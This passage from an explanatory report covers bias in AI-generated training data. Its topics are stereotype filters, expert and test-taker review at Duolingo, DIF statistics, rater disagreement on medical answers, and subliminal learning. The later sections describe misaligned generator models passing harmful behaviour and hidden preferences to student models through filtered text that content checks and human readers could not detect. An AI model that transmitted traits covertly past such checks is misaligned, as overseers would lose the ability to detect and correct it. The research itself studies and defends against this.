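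Newer filters may have a similar problem, because stereotypes refer to groups and a stereotype filter therefore searches text about groups. In Görge and colleagues' full run, the filter deleted 2.6 percent of the sentences that mentioned gender, 3.4 percent of those that mentioned age and 7.8 percent of those that mentioned religion. Sentences about religion may contain more stereotypes, which would justify part of the difference. But Görge and colleagues say that their filter has a high rate of false alarms, and they don't give separate figures for each religion. Their data contained 16,725 words for Christians and 377 for Buddhists, so a few dozen wrong deletions could noticeably change what a model learns about Buddhists.

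They consider the false alarms acceptable because the filter still reduces stereotypes when it removes too much. That is reasonable for gender, where half a million sentences are available, but harder to defend for small groups.

Filters can also delete people's accounts of being stereotyped. In SDARE-Bench, the speaker is the target of the stigma in 253 of the 777 stigmatising single queries. In one of these, a witness with a speech disability asks how to give clear answers when lawyers keep interrupting. A filter that removes every text containing stigma would remove that question along with the insults. Models may also need some examples of harmful text to learn to recognise it. Görge and colleagues cite an experiment with 1.5-billion-parameter models in which filtering toxic text out of the pretraining data made the models write less of it, but also made them somewhat worse at recognising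 it.

### Whether models trained on cleaned data do better

Görge and colleagues then tested whether a cleaner dataset produces a less biased model. The filter deleted 13,452 sentences with strong gender stereotypes from Small Heap, and a second program changed some of the remaining sentences about men into sentences about women. A simple version of that program changed about 190,000 sentences, and a version that checked grammar and facts changed about 80,000. The team fine-tuned three models, with 0.6, 1 and 8 billion parameters, on the resulting datasets.

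They also fine-tuned each model on a similar amount of the uncleaned text. Many earlier studies left out this control and compared the trained model only with the model before training. The table shows why this control matters, with results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and the careful version of the cleaning.

| Test (best possible value) | Before training | Trained on uncleaned text | Trained on cleaned text |
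|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs: stereotypical sentence preferred (50%) | 64.1% | 60.3% | 62.5% |
| BBQ: gender bias score (0) | 0.112 | 0.016 | 0.077 |
| RedditBias: difference between groups (0) | −4.75 | −1.16 | −1.55 |
| HONEST: hurtful completions (0) | 0.147 | 0.124 | 0.121 |
| HellaSwag: general ability (100%) | 60.0% | 53.6% | 54.6% |

Most of the apparent benefit of training on cleaned text came from the extra training itself, as did the loss of general ability in the two Llama models. The model trained on cleaned text looks less biased than the original on all four bias tests, but the one trained on uncleaned text also improved, and it improved more on three of the four. Across all three models and four tests, training on carefully cleaned text gave a better result than training on uncleaned text in only 4 of 12 comparisons, and the simple cleaning did no better.

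A fifth test did show an effect of the cleaning. The models completed sentences such as "The nurse is a …" for ten stereotypically female and ten stereotypically male jobs, and Görge and colleagues counted the words for men and women in 2,000 completions per model. Training Llama 3.1 on cleaned rather than uncleaned text raised the female share of these words from about 20 to 53 percent for the male jobs and from 60 to 74 percent for the female jobs. The model wrote about women more often in both groups, which made the split almost even for the male jobs but strengthened the stereotype for the female jobs.

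That result probably owes more to the swapped sentences than to the filter, which affected far fewer sentences. Görge and colleagues didn't train a model on data that was only filtered, so the experiment can't show how much deleting stereotypes achieves by itself. They suspect it achieves little after pretraining. The cleaned dataset had about 19 million tokens (words or pieces of words), a tiny amount compared with what the models had already been trained on, and leaving out a stereotype doesn't remove one a model has already learned. Filtering the pretraining data might work better, but they didn't test it because training a large model from scratch is very expensive. Even with filtered pretraining data, a model could pick up a trait from text that never mentions it, which researchers call subliminal learning.

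### What European law requires

Under Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, developers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in education and employment, must examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination and take suitable measures against them. The same duty applies to any synthetic text in the data.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems a few days before they were due to apply on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Garrigues, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed fields such as education and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that have their own safety laws, such as toys. Görge and colleagues complain that neither the official standards nor the codes of practice explain how to find and reduce bias in ordinary text, so developers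 have to choose their own filters and thresholds.

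## Expert review and what it catches

Automated filters miss many implied stereotypes, so developers who need more certainty also use expert review, in which people with subject knowledge or training in fairness accept, edit or reject each item. Publishers of language tests have developed the practice furthest. Scores on these tests can determine who gets a university place, and people from all over the world take the same test, so a detail that puts off one group can make the results unfair.

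### How Duolingo reviews its test items

Duolingo, the language-learning company, runs an online English test that people mostly use to apply to universities. Language models write its reading passages and conversations, and many of the questions about them. According to *Responsible AI for Test Equity and Quality* (Burstein, LaFlair and colleagues, 2024), experts first define the skill that a task should measure, such as academic reading, and specify the kinds of text it needs. They then give OpenAI's GPT-4 a few example texts and ask for many more on chosen topics.

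The new items first pass through automated filters. According to Duolingo's *DET technical manual* (2025), language models check for biased or discriminatory wording, and a separate screen catches words no item should contain, such as terms for particular acts of violence.

People then read every remaining item in two rounds. In the item quality review, subject experts correct the English, check the facts and listen to any recordings. In the fairness and bias review, two or three people judge each item against written guidelines. Duolingo chooses these reviewers to represent a variety of identities, countries, jobs and languages. It trains them to look for specialised knowledge that would give some test takers an advantage, and for content that might offend or distract a test taker, including cultural stereotypes and descriptions of violence. Duolingo drops any item that editing can't fix.

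The company also mixes training items into the reviewers' normal work, gives them feedback on their answers, and tracks how long they take and how often they agree with one another.

A conference presentation by Duolingo (2024) describes the remaining steps. Approved items are piloted before they count towards anyone's score. Once they are in use, analysts search test takers' answers for signs of bias, and a second fairness and bias review follows. Burstein and colleagues add that the team uses what reviewers find to improve the prompts, filters and guidelines. Pearson's *How do we keep language testing fair for everyone?* describes a similar combination of diverse reviewers and statistical checks for another English test.

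These are companies' accounts of their own products. The review also has a narrower aim than removing stereotypes, which is to keep anything other than a person's English from affecting the score. A passage about a kind, motherly nurse probably distracts nobody, so reviewers who apply this standard may reasonably let it through, but it could still do harm in a training set.

### Why test makers want human readers

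Stowe and colleagues, who built filters for another English test, describe human review and revision as "of course still necessary". They see a filter as a way to save reviewers time and help them miss fewer unfair texts. They add that fairness means something different in each test, so guidelines and prompts written for one may not suit another. People can adapt to a new setting without new labelled examples.

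Burstein and colleagues argue for expert review partly from tradition, since test makers reviewed test items for fairness long before language models existed. They say that generated text also needs reviewers who know its typical faults, such as invented facts, which rarely occur in items that people write.

None of these practitioners treats reviewers as infallible. Duolingo says in an article on fairness that "humans aren't perfect" and that experts have biases of their own. It gives this as its reason for examining test takers' answers after reviewers have approved an item.

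### Checking reviewers against test takers' answers

Language tests are unusually useful for judging expert review because they come with test takers' answers. In most datasets, the only evidence that an item is fair is a reader's judgment. In a test, analysts can also check the answers for differential item functioning (DIF), a difference in how equally able test takers from different groups do on the same item.

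Duolingo's example is a prompt about cricket. Indian test takers know more about the game, on average, than people from many European countries. They may therefore write or say more about it even when their English is no better.

A gap between two groups' results is not enough to establish differential item functioning (DIF). Suppose that 80 percent of strong test takers and 40 percent of weak ones answer an item correctly, whichever group they belong to. If three quarters of group A but only one quarter of group B are strong, then 70 percent of group A and 50 percent of group B will answer correctly. The item has no DIF, because the whole gap comes from the difference in ability.

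Analysts can separate ability from group membership with logistic regression, which estimates how each affects the chance of a correct answer:

logit P(correct) = b0 + b1 × ability + b2 × group

The logit of a probability P is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(P / (1 − P)). "Group" is 0 for members of one group and 1 for members of the other. The number b0 sets how easy the item is, and b1 sets how quickly the chance of success rises with ability. The number b2 is the difference between the groups that remains after accounting for ability. If b2 is not zero, equally able people from different groups have different chances of success.

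If b2 is −0.5, a person in group 0 whose logit is 0 has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly, while an equally able person in group 1 has a logit of −0.5 and a 38 percent chance. For a stronger pair, also equally able, with logits of 2 and 1.5, the chances are 88 and 82 percent. An estimate of b2 is almost never exactly zero, so analysts test whether it is further from zero than chance would explain.

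This model assumes uniform DIF, meaning that an item favours the same group at every level of ability. An extra term, b3 × ability × group, can detect items where the gap changes with ability, such as one that is unfair only to weaker members of a group. Duolingo also examines combinations of characteristics, such as age and gender, because an item might disadvantage older women but not older men or younger women. It compares people with different screen sizes too, in case a picture item partly measures how well someone can see a small screen.

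#### What DIF can't detect

Ability usually means the person's overall score on the same test. If every item disadvantaged a group equally, the model would treat its members' lower scores as lower ability, and no item would stand out. DIF can therefore reveal items that are less fair than the rest, but it can't show whether the whole test is fair.

DIF does not measure stereotypes directly either. The cricket prompt contains no stereotype, and an insulting passage might leave everyone's answers unchanged. The method also requires many people to answer each item, which rules it out for text meant only to train a model.

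### Biases that survive review

In 2023, Duolingo researchers compared differential item functioning (DIF) in human-written and AI-generated items, all of which had already passed a human fairness review. Test takers filled in words with missing letters in a passage, and their score on the item was the share they completed correctly. The researchers used test takers' operating systems as a rough sign of wealth, because Mac users tend to be better off.

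The two sets of items had similar amounts of DIF overall, though the amounts differed for certain groups of test takers. The researchers concluded that reviewers can't identify every bias in advance, no matter how an item was produced. They recommended that test makers use reviewers who represent the diversity of the test takers.

Expert review does seem incomplete, since DIF remained after it. But the comparison included no unreviewed items, so it doesn't show how much bias the reviewers removed or whether the model's first drafts were as fair as the human writers'. The model might have produced far more unfair items than the human writers did, with the reviewers catching most of the excess. To find out, someone would have to give unreviewed items to real test takers, perhaps in a practice test where the scores don't matter.

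In a more recent study, described in a conference report (Duolingo, 2025), four Duolingo researchers compared trained reviewers' judgments with the results of logistic regression. The reviewers detected DIF between genders more easily than DIF between nationalities. The researchers think this is because people around the world are more aware of gender fairness. Items with pictures were also slightly easier to judge, possibly because pictures offer more obvious clues.

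A writing prompt about academic preferences turned out to favour Chinese test takers. "It wasn't something we would have flagged as problematic," said Jacqueline Church, one of the researchers.

The report ranks the types of DIF by how easily reviewers detected them but gives no detection rates, so it doesn't show that reviewers are good at finding any of them. It does suggest that reviewers are better at noticing biases that are already widely discussed. If the same is true of stereotypes, they would notice the stereotype of a helpless woman in a story sooner than a cliché about a nationality they know little about.

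The finding also somewhat supports the advice to use more diverse reviewers, but diversity may not be enough. A reviewer from China might recognise a familiar topic in the writing prompt but be unable to predict that it would raise Chinese test takers' scores.

High ratings for quality don't rule out DIF either. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test*, Wróblewska, Grabek and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write a test for a university course on language processing. Students and experts rated its overall quality highly, and the items distinguished well between stronger and weaker students. A check for uniform DIF still flagged two items for review. A flag directs experts to a possible problem they might otherwise have missed, but it doesn't prove that the item is biased.

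### How much depends on the reader

Research on medical chatbots gives a better idea of how far different experts disagree. For *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024), Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues collected 17,099 ratings of bias in answers by Med-PaLM 2, a Google medical model. Some of the ratings compared its answers with those of its predecessor or of physicians. The raters judged model answers rather than dataset items, and the models are now old, but the study is still useful here because several kinds of reader judged the same text.

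The raters were physicians, experts in health equity (the study of unfair differences in health between groups), and consumers. They looked for six forms of bias, including stereotypical language, information that is wrong for some groups, and failure to challenge a prejudiced question. Most of the questions came from EquityMedQA, seven collections the researchers had assembled to provoke biased answers.

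| What the raters judged | Physicians who reported bias (%) | Health equity experts who reported bias (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to a mixture of 240 ordinary and provocative questions | 7.8 | 22.0 |
| Answers to the EquityMedQA questions | 14.1 | 12.6 |
| Pairs of answers to hand-written questions that differ in a person's identity or other context | 12.7 | 18.3 |

The percentages are shares of ratings. The difference is clearly too large to be chance only in the first row. On that mixture of questions, a project that hired physicians instead of health equity experts would have found about a third as much bias. But for ordinary health questions that people type into a search engine, physicians reported more bias than the equity experts did.

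Consumers rated only the mixed set, and they reported more bias than either group of experts. Younger consumers reported more bias than older ones, and Black consumers reported more than white ones. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that consumers may draw on a wider range of experience, but may also report bias out of caution when a question requires expertise they lack. Agreement within each group was modest or poor, depending on how the researchers measured it.

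Most of these questions had no answer key, so a higher rate of reported bias could mean that raters caught more real bias or that they raised more false alarms. Nine questions from an earlier study of racial myths in medicine provide a better check, because some of the wrong answers are well known. Five physicians and five health equity experts rated each of Med-PaLM 2's answers. One answer repeated the false belief that Black and white patients have skin of different thickness, and only one physician and one equity expert flagged it. Most raters also accepted answers that recommended older kidney function formulas, which adjust for race, over newer ones that don't.

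Pfohl and colleagues conclude that their procedure may miss more bias than they would like, perhaps because the raters were tired or had too many things to look for. Nine questions are too few to estimate a general error rate, but missing a familiar medical myth is a serious failure for expert readers.

#### Combining several readers' votes

When individual readers miss this much, the rule for combining their votes matters. Suppose each reader catches 20 percent of stereotyped items, the rate for the skin myth, and wrongly flags 5 percent of sound ones, and that their errors are independent.

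| Readers and rule | Stereotyped items caught (%) | Sound items wrongly flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 20 | 5 |
| Three readers, one flag is enough | 49 | 14 |
| Three readers, two must agree | 10 | 0.7 |
| Five readers, one flag is enough | 67 | 23 |

If two of three readers must agree, the panel catches half as many stereotyped items as a single reader would. Pfohl and colleagues also found higher rates of bias when one vote was enough than when a majority had to agree.

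A majority vote makes sense for settling a disputed label, but it is a poor way to find subtle faults that most readers miss. Acting on a single flag produces more false alarms, which matter less if a flag leads to a second look than if it deletes the item. As with automated detectors, extra readers would help less in practice than in the table, because they miss some of the same faults.

### Accurate text can still contain stereotypes

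Most reviewers of medical text check whether the medicine is correct, not whether the text contains stereotypes. A physician doing this has no reason to object to a clinical vignette that has a correct diagnosis, realistic laboratory values and a sound explanation, but also mentions that the nurse "was not surprised" when an immigrant missed his appointment.

In *Faculty-precepted AI-generated clinical cases in preclinical biochemistry*, published in November 2026, Banerjee, Haddad and colleagues describe a course in which 81 first-year medical students in Dubai used ChatGPT and other chatbots to write cases for tutorials. The first prompts named the biochemical process that a case should illustrate, and later ones asked for a patient with an age, a history and symptoms. A stereotype could easily enter through these personal details.

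Teachers checked that each case was factually correct, matched the learning objectives, and gave no inappropriate treatment advice. Nobody systematically audited the cases for demographic bias. The cases may contain no stereotypes, but the teachers' approval is not evidence of that.

Even the factual check had gaps. In group interviews, students said that professors often noticed mistakes only during or after a presentation, when the class had already heard them. Some wished a teacher had looked at their cases beforehand.

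Studies of model-written teaching material in health professions education assess clinical accuracy more often than bias. *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education* (Zouakia, Szymczak and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 72 studies of model-written teaching cases, exam questions and simulation scenarios. Experts reviewed the material in 56 of them, usually in panels of ten or fewer. Of the 62 studies that evaluated the material, 38 assessed its clinical accuracy and only eight assessed bias.

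The experts themselves looked for bias in only four of those eight studies. One study invited them to point out anything they found biased or stereotypical, and another had them rate the possibility of demographic bias. The remaining four relied on statistics, such as comparing the generated patients with real disease rates. Experts in other studies could still have mentioned a stereotype unprompted, since 18 studies collected open comments. But experts given a form about accuracy, clarity and difficulty will probably concentrate on those.

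*Artificial Intelligence in Script Concordance Test Development*, a September 2026 guide by medical educators, recommends auditing for bias and representation as a separate step when writing a test with AI. It gives the example of a model that makes most heart patients male, and advises teachers to revise some cases to include women with less typical heart attack symptoms. Teachers have to look at the cases together to follow this advice.

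### What a clean sample establishes

Duolingo's reviewers read every item, which takes a lot of time. If three people each spent two minutes on every item in a set of 30,000, the work would take 3,000 hours. Training sets can be far larger, so projects often have experts read only a sample. Sometimes, as in SDARE-Bench, the sample is used only to choose a model that judges the rest.

Suppose that experts read a random 300 of the 30,000 items and find no fault. If a share p of the whole dataset is faulty, the chance of such a clean sample is:

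(1 − p)³⁰⁰

For p = 0.01, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05, so a dataset with 1 percent faulty items would pass the check about one time in twenty. By the usual 95 percent standard, the experts can't rule out a fault rate of about 1 percent, or 300 faulty items in this dataset.

The same reasoning works for a sample of any size, n. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

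highest fault rate still plausible ≈ 3 / n

The table gives the exact values, rounded.

| Items read without finding a fault | Highest plausible fault rate | Faulty items in a set of 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 7,800 |
| 100 | 3% | 890 |
| 300 | 1% | 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 30 |

The true number may be much lower than these upper limits, but small samples leave a lot of room for doubt. In Zouakia and colleagues' review, 22 studies evaluated ten items or fewer. Even if all ten items are free of stereotypes, a quarter of the generator's output could still contain them.

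The calculation also assumes that the experts notice every fault they read. If they catch only a share s of the faults, the limit rises to about 3 / (n × s). With 300 items and experts who catch half of the stereotypes, the fault rate could still be as high as about 2 percent, or 600 items in the full set. If they catch a fifth, as with the skin myth, the limit is about 5 percent, or 1,500 items.

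A clean sample is even less informative about small groups. Suppose 300 of the 30,000 items concern Buddhists, and half of those are stereotyped. A random sample of 300 items would include only about three that concern Buddhists. The chance that it includes none of the 150 stereotyped ones is 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22 percent. Reviewers can reduce this risk by reading extra items about small groups, though searching for them with a word list will find only the items that name the group.

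## What checking texts one by one cannot find

More or better reviewers catch more faulty texts, but they don't help when no single text is faulty. A stereotype may exist only as a pattern across the dataset, and a model can pass a trait to another model trained on its text even when the text has nothing to do with the trait.

### A skew without a faulty vignette

Suppose that 40 percent of real patients with some condition belong to a particular group, but 84 percent of the patients in a set of generated vignettes do. The example is invented, but its 44-point gap matches the median gap that Docking and colleagues found for Black patients in o3-mini's vignettes in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*.

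Each vignette describes a plausible patient with a correct diagnosis. A reader who sees one patient from a group learns very little about whether the vignettes overrepresent that group, because many real patients belong to it too. An automated filter that scores each vignette separately can't detect the skew either.

Ten vignettes together are much more informative. If a share p of the patients belong to the group, the chance that at least eight of ten do is:

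P(8 or more of 10) = 45p⁸(1 − p)² + 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰

The three terms are the chances of exactly eight, nine and ten. They add up to about 79 percent for the generated set, where p = 0.84, and about 1 percent for a representative set, where p = 0.40.

A person who reads ten vignettes in a row therefore has a good chance of noticing the skew, but only if they keep count and know the real share. This is unlikely in most reviews, because reviewers judge each item against a guideline, and a project may divide the items among several people. If ten reviewers read one vignette each, they could all correctly approve what they read and still miss the skew.

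*Combating gender bias in generative large language models* reports a real case of this kind, from a test of GPT-4 as a virtual patient for medical students. In most scenarios, the mix of men and women differed significantly from the expected mix, but the histories that male and female patients gave did not differ significantly. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the case illustrates how a skew can affect who appears in a dataset without affecting what the texts say about them.

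### Counting against a reference

To find such a skew, someone has to record the relevant attribute for every item, add up the results and compare them with a reference. The usual statistical test is the chi-square goodness-of-fit test:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

With 100 of the invented vignettes, the expected counts are 40 patients in the group and 60 outside it, and the observed counts are 84 and 16. χ² is therefore 44²/40 + 44²/60, or about 81. With two categories, chance alone gives a value above 3.84 one time in twenty, so a value of 81 rules out chance for practical purposes.

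The χ² value also grows with the size of the dataset. If 440 of 1,000 patients belonged to the group instead of the expected 400, χ² would be 6.7. That is statistically significant, but a four-point gap may not matter. Docking and colleagues therefore used the test alongside their minimum gap of 20 points. Both models' racial distributions were wrong for all 18 conditions by the test alone, a few more than the 20-point rule flagged. Thresholds of 10 and 30 points led to the same general conclusions.

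They also checked whether the models had written the same vignette repeatedly. Vocabulary overlap between two comparable vignettes averaged 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, and fewer than 0.1 percent of pairs were near-duplicates. A program that removes duplicates would therefore have left the dataset almost unchanged, even though the patients varied much less than the wording.

#### Choosing the reference

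The test requires an agreed reference population, and there is often more than one candidate. Docking and colleagues compared their patients with published US figures for each disease. *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts* compares invented patients with the population of the United Kingdom. Two older OpenAI models each generated 250 patients from prompts that specified no demographics. The models gave the ages directly, and a classifier based on census data inferred sex and ethnicity from the names.

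The choice of reference can reverse the result. Suppose the group in the invented case makes up 15 percent of the population but 40 percent of patients with the condition. A dataset in which 40 percent of patients belong to the group matches the disease figures but differs from the population figures by 25 points. A dataset with 15 percent matches the population figures but differs from the disease figures by the same amount. The disease figures seem right for training a diagnostic model, and the population figures for a set of people registering with a new doctor. A teacher might prefer equal numbers, so that students see the condition in every group. It makes sense to choose the reference before counting, since otherwise a developer can pick whichever one makes the dataset look best.

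Stories have no real population to match. Le Jeune and colleagues used lift for StereoTales, which needs no outside figures but can't show whether a difference is larger than in real life.

A count also covers only the categories that researchers choose. Docking and colleagues used those from the earlier study of GPT-4 so that they could compare the results. Those categories leave out Native American, multiracial, non-binary and transgender patients, so the results would not show a skew affecting any of these groups. The categories also treat "Hispanic" as a race, although it is usually considered an ethnicity.

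Adding categories and combinations to an analysis produces more false alarms. The 19 attributes in StereoTales form 171 pairs and 969 sets of three. If an analyst tested all 171 pairs at the usual 5 percent level in a dataset with no real links, about nine would look significant by chance. Statistical corrections reduce these false alarms but make weaker patterns harder to find, especially in small groups.

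### Biases that cancel out

Even a careful count of the finished text can miss a bias if another bias offsets it. *AI Patient Simulators Train Doctors on Biased Stereotypes* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a September 2026 preprint about simulated patients, chatbots that medical students interview for practice. The students' task was to screen patients for PrEP, a medicine that people without HIV take to avoid infection. The researchers used a fixed set of questions to simulate 4,320 conversations, an average of 20 for each of 216 combinations of six demographic factors.

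To simulate a patient of this kind, a model first writes a script with the patient's history and then improvises the patient's answers in a role-play. The researchers examined the two steps separately. Female patients drank more alcohol in the scripts, but the model portrayed them as drinking less in the role-play. The two biases cancelled out in the final conversations, so a teacher who checked only the conversations would have missed both.

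When two biases cancel out, changing one part of the system can expose the other bias. Suppose, with invented numbers, that women in the scripts have two more drinks a week than men, and the role-play lowers the women's number by two. If a medical school then replaces the scripts with fairer ones, in which men and women drink the same amount, the female patients will have two fewer drinks a week than the male patients.

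Other links remained visible. Anal sex came up in all the gay men's cases, 83 percent of the bisexual men's and 3 percent of the heterosexual men's. The six demographic factors together accounted for 32 percent of the variation in the patients' sexual risk. A patient's education strongly predicted the social and economic status the model assigned.

We should expect some connection between orientation and sexual practice, and Yesil gives no real-world rates to support the claim that the model exaggerated clinical reality. Still, at a rate of 100 percent, students never see a gay patient for whom the assumption is wrong. Yesil worries that they will learn to infer risk from a patient's identity instead of asking about behaviour. The study covers only one medical scenario, so it doesn't show how often biases cancel out elsewhere.

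Dataset projects often work in stages too. For SDARE-Bench, smaller models planned the items and larger ones wrote them. To find offsetting biases, a developer would have to keep the plans and count attributes in both the plans and the finished text.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Counting works only if the text mentions the group and the trait. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from text that mentions neither. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, Nature, April 2026) describes the main experiments.

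The researchers started with a base model and gave it a trait, for example by telling it to love owls. This model, called the generator, then wrote only sequences of numbers. A program removed every sequence that did not fit a strict format. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model, called the student, on the remaining sequences and asked it questions such as what its favourite animal was.

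According to Nature Asia's press release *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students named their generator's favourite animal or tree more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent when the generator had no favourite. Favourites also passed through computer code. In another experiment, the generator was misaligned, which means it behaved in harmful ways its developers would not want. Its student began to give harmful answers too, although the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Misalignment also passed through written solutions to mathematics problems, even when the researchers kept only the correct and harmless ones.

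*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account of the work, describes a search of the data for traces of the traits. The researchers asked language models to classify the texts, and they also showed a model examples in its prompt instead of training it on them. Neither method detected the traits reliably. The researchers then read many examples themselves and found no traces.

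#### Why it can happen

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain the effect. Here is a simplified version, for a student that learns to match the generator's numerical outputs. Both models start with the same parameters. Let d be the small change to those parameters that gave the generator its trait. For any given prompt, d changes the generator's output by about J × d, where J is a table of how much each output changes when each parameter does. Ordinary training then moves the student's parameters by:

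s = η × Jᵀ × J × d

Here η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step, and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. To compare the directions of the two changes, multiply them together:

d · s = η × |J × d|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the generator and normally moves towards it. This holds whatever the prompt is about. If the two models started with different parameters, the student would have a different J, and the product could be negative.

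The theorem covers a single, very small step of training. It doesn't predict how much of a trait a student will acquire, or which traits pass most easily.

### Paraphrases that contradict the trait

In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested ordinary sentences, which are more typical training data than numbers, and fixed their meaning in advance. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, instructed to love a certain animal, then paraphrased them as faithfully as possible. A model judge scored each paraphrase for faithfulness from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95 and contained no words related to the animal.

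They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of these paraphrases and asked it 50 questions about its favourite animal, 200 times each. They fine-tuned a control student on paraphrases that the same model wrote without the instruction. In a second experiment, the sentences attacked the animal, for example by calling dolphins "vicious bullies". The table shows how many percentage points more often the first student named the animal than the control student.

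| Animal the generator favoured | Unrelated sentences | Sentences against the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 | +18.1 |
| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
| Owl | +3.6 (could be chance) | Not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 | Not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 | Not tested |

Training on thousands of insults to dolphins gave the model about the same preference for dolphins as training on sentences about microscopes did. Frequent mention of dolphins doesn't explain this, because the control student was trained on similar insults and its preference hardly changed.

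The generator might have softened the insults, so a second model judge rescored a sample. It rejected only 1 to 2 percent of the paraphrases that the first had accepted. The researchers found nine rejected paraphrases that really had weakened or reversed the insult, which seems too few to matter. But no person checked the accepted paraphrases, so subtle differences in meaning may remain. Gisler and colleagues also point out that paraphrasing doesn't require a model to express an opinion. Text that argues against a trait more directly might still block it.

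### Filtering by effect instead of content

If a text's content shows no sign of a problem, a filter might instead use data attribution, which tries to estimate how the text affects a model. The simplest method compares the direction in which a training example moves the model's parameters with the direction that would make the model more likely to answer "dog" when asked for its favourite animal. The closer the two directions are, the more the example probably contributed to that answer.

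In September 2026, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues tested three such methods on number sequences in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* They used three models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and three animals for each model. They ranked the data by its estimated influence, removed 10 to 90 percent from the top or bottom of the ranking, and trained new students on the rest.

The researchers' method worked best for a preference for dogs in Qwen2.5-3B. The 30 percent of sequences with the highest scores alone produced the full effect, and a student trained only on low-scoring sequences named dogs less often than the original model did. The method worked less well for elephants. In Olmo-3-7B, ranking whole sequences had almost no effect for any animal except dogs. The researchers found no consistent explanation for these differences.

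Ignoring selected tokens during training generally worked better than removing whole sequences. The signal seems to be in a small share of tokens scattered over many sequences, so a filter that accepts or rejects whole sequences is poorly suited to removing it. The most effective method overall identified tokens on which generators with different favourite animals would disagree. To use it, a developer needs several versions of the generator that differ only in the trait.

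All these methods also require the developer to know the trait in advance. The attribution scores start from the answer "dog", which a developer would think to use only if they already suspected a preference for dogs. Attribution is therefore more useful for tracing a known problem to its source than for checking a new dataset.

### How far the effect reaches

Subliminal learning mostly requires the generator and the student to have the same base model. Numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano passed on a preference to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Cloud and colleagues found one exception, between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and suspect that OpenAI trained both from the same earlier version. Gisler and colleagues mention a 2025 experiment in which traits passed between unrelated models, but the text in that experiment still contained associations with the trait, which a content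 filter might find.

This condition limits the danger from web pages, whose generated text comes from many different models. The danger is greater when a company trains a model on its own output or fine-tunes an open model on text from another model built from the same base. Even then, the student already has whatever stereotypes the shared base model learned in pretraining, so it could newly acquire only a bias that entered the generator later, through fine-tuning or an instruction in its prompt.

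The effect also varies by model and by preference. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the number experiment with three small models in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They obtained the original result in Qwen2.5-7B, a weaker effect in Google's Gemma 3, and almost none in Mistral's Ministral 8B. Some preferences reversed in Qwen, which named elephants, dogs and tigers less often after training on numbers from a generator that favoured them.

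Preferences for politicians passed more strongly than preferences for animals. Qwen named Donald Trump in about 0.06 percent of its answers after training on ordinary numbers, and in about 78 percent after training on numbers from a generator that favoured him. Chess moves carried preferences less well than numbers. Single digits carried more than three-digit numbers, although van der Weijden and colleagues had expected the opposite because single digits leave less room for a hidden signal. Researchers can't yet predict which data will pass on a trait.

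Some of the answers were also a sign that the model was damaged. Qwen gave a clean one-word answer 99 percent of the time before it was trained on numbers from generators with a favourite animal, and only about half the time afterwards. A developer might notice the damage without knowing about the animal.

Whether a preference passes from one model to another also depends on the setting. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026), a preference for whales passed through news summaries nearly every time, while a preference for giraffes did not pass at all. When the training texts were step-by-step solutions, the preference showed clearly only if the test question also asked for reasoning. The paper cites two studies in which the effect disappeared when the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, differed between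 training and testing. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a study of 30 traits, also describes the effect as apparently brittle.

Nature Asia reports that Cloud and colleagues consider the simplicity of the traits they tested a limitation and want research on more complex ones. A favourite animal is a single word that a model either names or doesn't, and the generators had instructions to think about the animal all the time. A stereotype links a group to a trait across many situations, and a generator usually expresses it less insistently. However, misalignment is more complex than a favourite animal, and it also passed between models. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* that social biases can pass to a model through filtered text. None of these experiments establishes how often this happens by accident in ordinary datasets.

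### Testing the generator and recording where text came from

Cloud and colleagues argue that safety tests may have to examine where models and data came from, as well as how a model behaves. Gisler and colleagues suggest testing the generator itself and tracking the provenance of data, meaning where it came from.

Testing the generator can reveal stereotypes even when the dataset it wrote describes no people, as with mathematics solutions. A developer can ask the generator for a thousand stories or patient cases and count the stereotypes in them. The test should resemble free writing, because a model can score almost perfectly on BBQ's multiple-choice questions and still write harmful stereotypes.

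The developer also has to test the generator in the same state as when it wrote the data. In the paraphrase experiment, GPT-4.1 nano's preference came entirely from an instruction in the prompt. Without that instruction, the model would have appeared normal, even though its paraphrases had been enough to change the student. A useful record therefore includes the exact model version, its base model, any later fine-tuning and the full prompts. It could also include which filters the project used and how many items each removed, so that others can count the same attributes before and after filtering.

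#### When nobody knows the trait

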